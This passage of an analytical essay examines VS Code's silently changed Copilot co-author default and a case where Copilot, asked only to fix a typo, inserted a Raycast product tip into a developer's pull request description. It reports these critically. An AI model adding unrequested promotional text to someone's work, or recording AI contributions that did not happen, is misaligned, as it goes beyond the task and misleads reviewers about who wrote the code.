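```

On 4 March 2026, Microsoft released a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor` that adds this line automatically. Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) lists three values for it, which should work as follows:

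| How the developer wrote the new `time.sleep` line | `off` | `chatAndAgent` | `all` |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| With an inline completion | No credit | No credit | Credit |
| By asking an agent | No credit | Credit | Credit |

So "all" means all AI-generated code, not all commits. The setting also doesn't affect commits developers make outside VS Code. At first, the default was `off`.

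According to Rudra (2026), reporting for the news site It's FOSS in May, Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, then proposed changing the default from `off` to `all`. Dmitriy Vasyura, a member of the VS Code team, approved the change and merged it on 16 April. It reached users on 22 April in version 1.117, but Microsoft didn't mention it in the release notes.

Microsoft announced the credit line a week later, in Visual Studio Code's notes for version 1.118 (2026), but described it as applying only "for chat and agent workflows". That was accurate for 1.118, which heise online's *WTF* tested and found set to `chatAndAgent` by default. But people using 1.117 had already had the broader setting for a week without an announcement.

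By then, developers were finding the line on commits they had written without Copilot, even with AI features disabled. VS Code has a single setting meant to turn those features off. Some months earlier, a member of the VS Code team who posts as bpasero had warned that a new AI feature might occasionally stay on despite this setting, and asked users to report any that did.

Vasyura apologised, acknowledged the false credit and the failure to respect the off switch, and promised a fix in version 1.119. That version came out on 6 May with the default back at `off`. Visual Studio Code's notes for 1.119 (2026) don't mention the changed default either, so a team that had read the previous notes and wanted the credit could lose it without knowing.

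### Two separate faults

Two independent faults occurred: Microsoft changed a default without telling users, and its editor recorded AI help that nobody had received.

Changing the default would have been a problem even if the credit line had always been accurate, because people who wanted `off` had no reason to select it while it was already the default. Microsoft couldn't tell them apart from people who had never seen the setting, and the new default applied to both. One user quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* called this "a sudden breaking change" and complained that it wasn't immediately visible. Anthropic at least showed a notice when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

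A notice wouldn't have fixed the false credit, though. Even a developer who has read about the setting and agrees with it shouldn't find Copilot named as co-author of a function they wrote by hand. The editor should add the credit line only when it can determine that Copilot contributed to the code.

Some complaints about false credit were wrong. In the thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, adithyassekhar worked out that the co-author line appeared because they had pressed Tab to accept a typo fix in a changelog. Another user, dhimmel, got the line after a completion changed one variable name. The setting worked as documented in both cases, but "co-author" is a misleading description of a program that fixed a typo.

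dhimmel also argued that if this counted as co-authorship, every tool that reformats code should credit itself too. The comparison is fair for a single word. It is weaker for a whole function, because a reviewer who knows that Black formatted some code learns almost nothing about whether the code is right, whereas knowing that a language model wrote it might make them check different things.

Vasyura denied any "ill intent" and said that some customers expected VS Code to identify AI-generated code, as many similar tools do. That may well be true, and nothing in these reports shows that Microsoft wanted the publicity. But customers who want the credit line could have turned it on themselves. The comparison with other tools also depends on who makes the commit. Crediting an agent is accurate when it writes both the code and the commit message, but VS Code was adding the credit to commits that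 people made themselves.

### A product tip in someone else's pull request

The promotion case became public on 30 March. Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, reported that a colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. According to Windows Central (2026), Copilot corrected the typo and also added text to the pull request's description. The text included a link and the claim that readers could "quickly spin up Copilot coding agent tasks" with Raycast, a search and productivity tool for Mac and Windows.

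TechRadar's *'This is horrific'* reported more than 11,000 affected pull requests. In pavo-etc's discussion thread *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, a commenter said that Copilot had been adding tips since May 2025, and a search of GitHub found about 1.5 million. The larger number probably includes every kind of tip, mostly in pull requests that Copilot had opened, so it doesn't show how often Copilot added one to a person's pull request description.

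GitHub disabled the tips the same day, both in pull requests that Copilot had created and in those it had only edited. Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, said that tips in Copilot's own pull requests weren't new. TechSpot (2026) reports that he said "the behavior became icky" once developers could bring Copilot into any pull request by mentioning it.

GitHub gave two explanations. Tim Rogers, Copilot's principal product manager, called it a "wrong judgement call", according to heise online. In a statement to Windows Latest (2026), GitHub blamed a "programming logic issue" and said it had no plans to put advertisements on its site. Raycast denied having an advertising deal. Both explanations could be partly true, since GitHub could have deliberately written tips for Copilot's own pull requests and failed to consider what would happen when Copilot edited somebody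 else's. In that case, only the tips' appearance in other people's pull requests would be a bug.

Rogers said the tips were there to help developers learn new ways to use the agent. In March, Microsoft introduced a VS Code feature with the same purpose. It shows tips in the chat panel at the start of a session, where only the user sees them and can dismiss them or turn them off. But everyone who reads a pull request can see a tip in its description, and because the description has a person's name on it, they may take the tip for that person's recommendation.

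GitHub handled a later case better. Turning on its Code Quality feature had also made Copilot review every pull request, including drafts, and every new push. In August, GitHub (2026) reversed this, accepting that "adding a reviewer should be your choice". It listed the three settings it had switched off and explained how to restore them. It also left the settings alone wherever a team had edited them, so it didn't override anyone's decision a second time.

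### Why these aren't ordinary overreach

Horvitz's rule works for an unrequested timeout because the same developer benefits if the agent guessed right and pays if it guessed wrong.

The Raycast tip doesn't fit that calculation. It didn't correct the typo, and it wouldn't have improved the developer's program even if every reader had followed the link. GitHub stood to gain if more people used Copilot, while the developer had to find the text and delete it. A company that counts its own gain as B can justify almost any interruption, since each one takes the user only a few seconds.

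The credit line is a harder case because it can serve someone other than Microsoft. It didn't help with the retry loop, and the developers who complained didn't want it, but a colleague reviewing the commit might want it. The name "Copilot" may be useful too, since the reviewer may want to know which tool wrote the code.

Both changes also got around the safeguards that the earlier views rely on. A developer who reads every line of a diff before accepting it will not see a co-author trailer, because the trailer is in the commit message rather than in a file. The program runs exactly as before, so tests can't catch the trailer, and neither can a comparison of syntax trees. The changes affected the project's record, meaning the commit messages and pull requests that explain who did what and why.

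### What a false record can do

When a program fails, developers often use `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line and in which commit. VS Code displays the same information when the user points at a line, and since March it has also shown co-authors. A developer tracing a fault can therefore be misled by a false credit. They might waste time looking for the kind of mistake an AI model makes, or assume that the named person never fully understood the code.

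The record also matters for licensing. The maintainers of an open-source project need to know that contributors have the right to submit their code, and a company selling its software may have to explain who wrote it. In *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, the Apache Software Foundation advises contributors to disclose AI help without implying that the AI is a legal author or a human co-author. VS Code's trailer used the same wording that credits a human co-author.

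An auditor might search a company's commits for signs of unapproved AI tools. The user Windows Central quoted was afraid of looking as if they used one. Nobody in these reports lost a job or faced discipline, so this harm is plausible but undocumented. But an employee accused because of a commit trailer would struggle to prove they had typed the code themselves.

Removing the credit line isn't always easy. A developer can amend the latest commit, but Git then gives it a new identifier. If colleagues already have the original, correcting the shared branch requires a force push, which many teams forbid. A project may therefore leave the false credit in place. The Raycast tip was easier to remove, since anyone with permission could edit the description.

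### What reviewers learn from the line

The best argument for automatic credit is that developers aren't the only people with an interest in knowing whether AI wrote the code. Reviewers decide whether to merge it, and maintainers may have to repair it years later. SWE-chat found more possible vulnerabilities in commits written almost entirely by agents, so reviewers have some reason to want to know which commits those are. Hiding AI help can leave them as uninformed as the maintainers who accepted Repairnator's patches, which were submitted under a human name.

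If the credit line is opt-in, the developer decides whether reviewers learn that AI was used. In the FreeBSD forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, some people suspected that the loudest objections came from users who wanted to conceal their use of AI. That suspicion is unfair to anyone whose hand-written code was labelled as co-authored by Copilot, but some developers probably do prefer not to disclose their use of AI.

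How much reviewers learn depends on how accurate and how common the line is. Suppose a project receives 1,000 commits, of which 600 contain AI-written code, and developers make half of each kind in VS Code. These invented figures give the following results:

| How the line works | Labelled commits that contain AI code | Unlabelled commits that contain AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, on by default, and nobody turns it off | 300 of 300 | 300 of 700 (43%) |
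| Accurate, opt-in, and used for one commit in ten | 30 of 30 | 570 of 970 (59%) |
| Added to every commit made in VS Code | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

With no labels, a reviewer would expect 60% of commits to contain AI code. The opt-in line hardly changes that estimate for an unlabelled commit. The default line lowers it to 43%, which is still far too high to treat a missing label as proof that a person wrote the code. In the last row, the label carries no information because it appears as often on hand-written code as on AI code. The real bug may have been less widespread, but each false credit makes the true ones less useful.

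Even an accurate credit line doesn't show how much of the code the AI wrote. One person in the FreeBSD thread asked whether co-author meant "25-75 or 50-50". The tool Git AI is designed to show this by recording which lines of code came from an AI. It stores the information in Git notes, which attach extra data to a commit without changing it. A reviewer could then see that Copilot had supplied one variable name in one commit and an entire module in another. Git AI can also link code to the conversation that produced it, which helps people understand the code but may expose things developers never meant to share. The tool offers access controls and can filter out passwords and personal data.

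### Who should choose the default

The organ-donor study suggests that a default mainly affects people who have no strong opinion. It won't stop someone determined to hide their use of AI, because they can switch off the credit line or commit from the command line. Crediting by default would inform reviewers about much of the unreported AI code if most of it comes from developers who never thought to mention it. If most comes from people who are hiding it, the default would achieve little, and a project would need a rule against hiding AI use.

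It seems better for a project to set its own rule than to leave the choice to Microsoft or to each developer. The project's members will read the record, and they know whether they need it for licensing or only out of curiosity. Apache's advice shows what such a rule might look like. The person who had creative control over the work goes under `authored-by`, any other person who contributed goes under `co-authored-by`, and a project that wants to name AI tools can put them under `ai-assisted-by`. Readers can then tell which contributors were people and which were AI tools.

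Editors could follow rules like this automatically. VS Code already reads settings from a file that teams can keep with their code, and users in the thread about version 1.117 shared the line to put in that file to turn the credit off. A team could use the same file to turn the credit on for everyone, which would be a standing permission, much like Black's configuration file.

Many projects have no such rule, so editors still need a default. An accurate credit line would be easier to justify as a default if it helped reviewers find mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers identical pull requests with a planted fault, showing the credit line to half the reviewers, and comparing how many in each group find the fault. The earlier findings on how people review code labelled as AI-written don't show whether the label helped anyone find a fault they would otherwise have missed.

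Microsoft would also need to measure how often the credit line is wrong. It could ask volunteers to log where their code came from, then compare the logs with the trailers and count false and missing credits separately. Until false credits are very rare, `off` is the safer default, because a false credit misleads reviewers about a named person's work, while a missing one leaves them no worse off than before.

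It isn't clear how many developers would choose the credit line if asked. Microsoft could find out by having VS Code show the line the first time a person commits AI-written code and offer to keep or remove it, with neither option preselected. If most people kept it, Microsoft would have good grounds for turning it on by default, this time with a notice. If most removed it but the reviewing experiment showed that labels help, developers and reviewers would want different things, and an editor's default would be a poor way to settle the disagreement.
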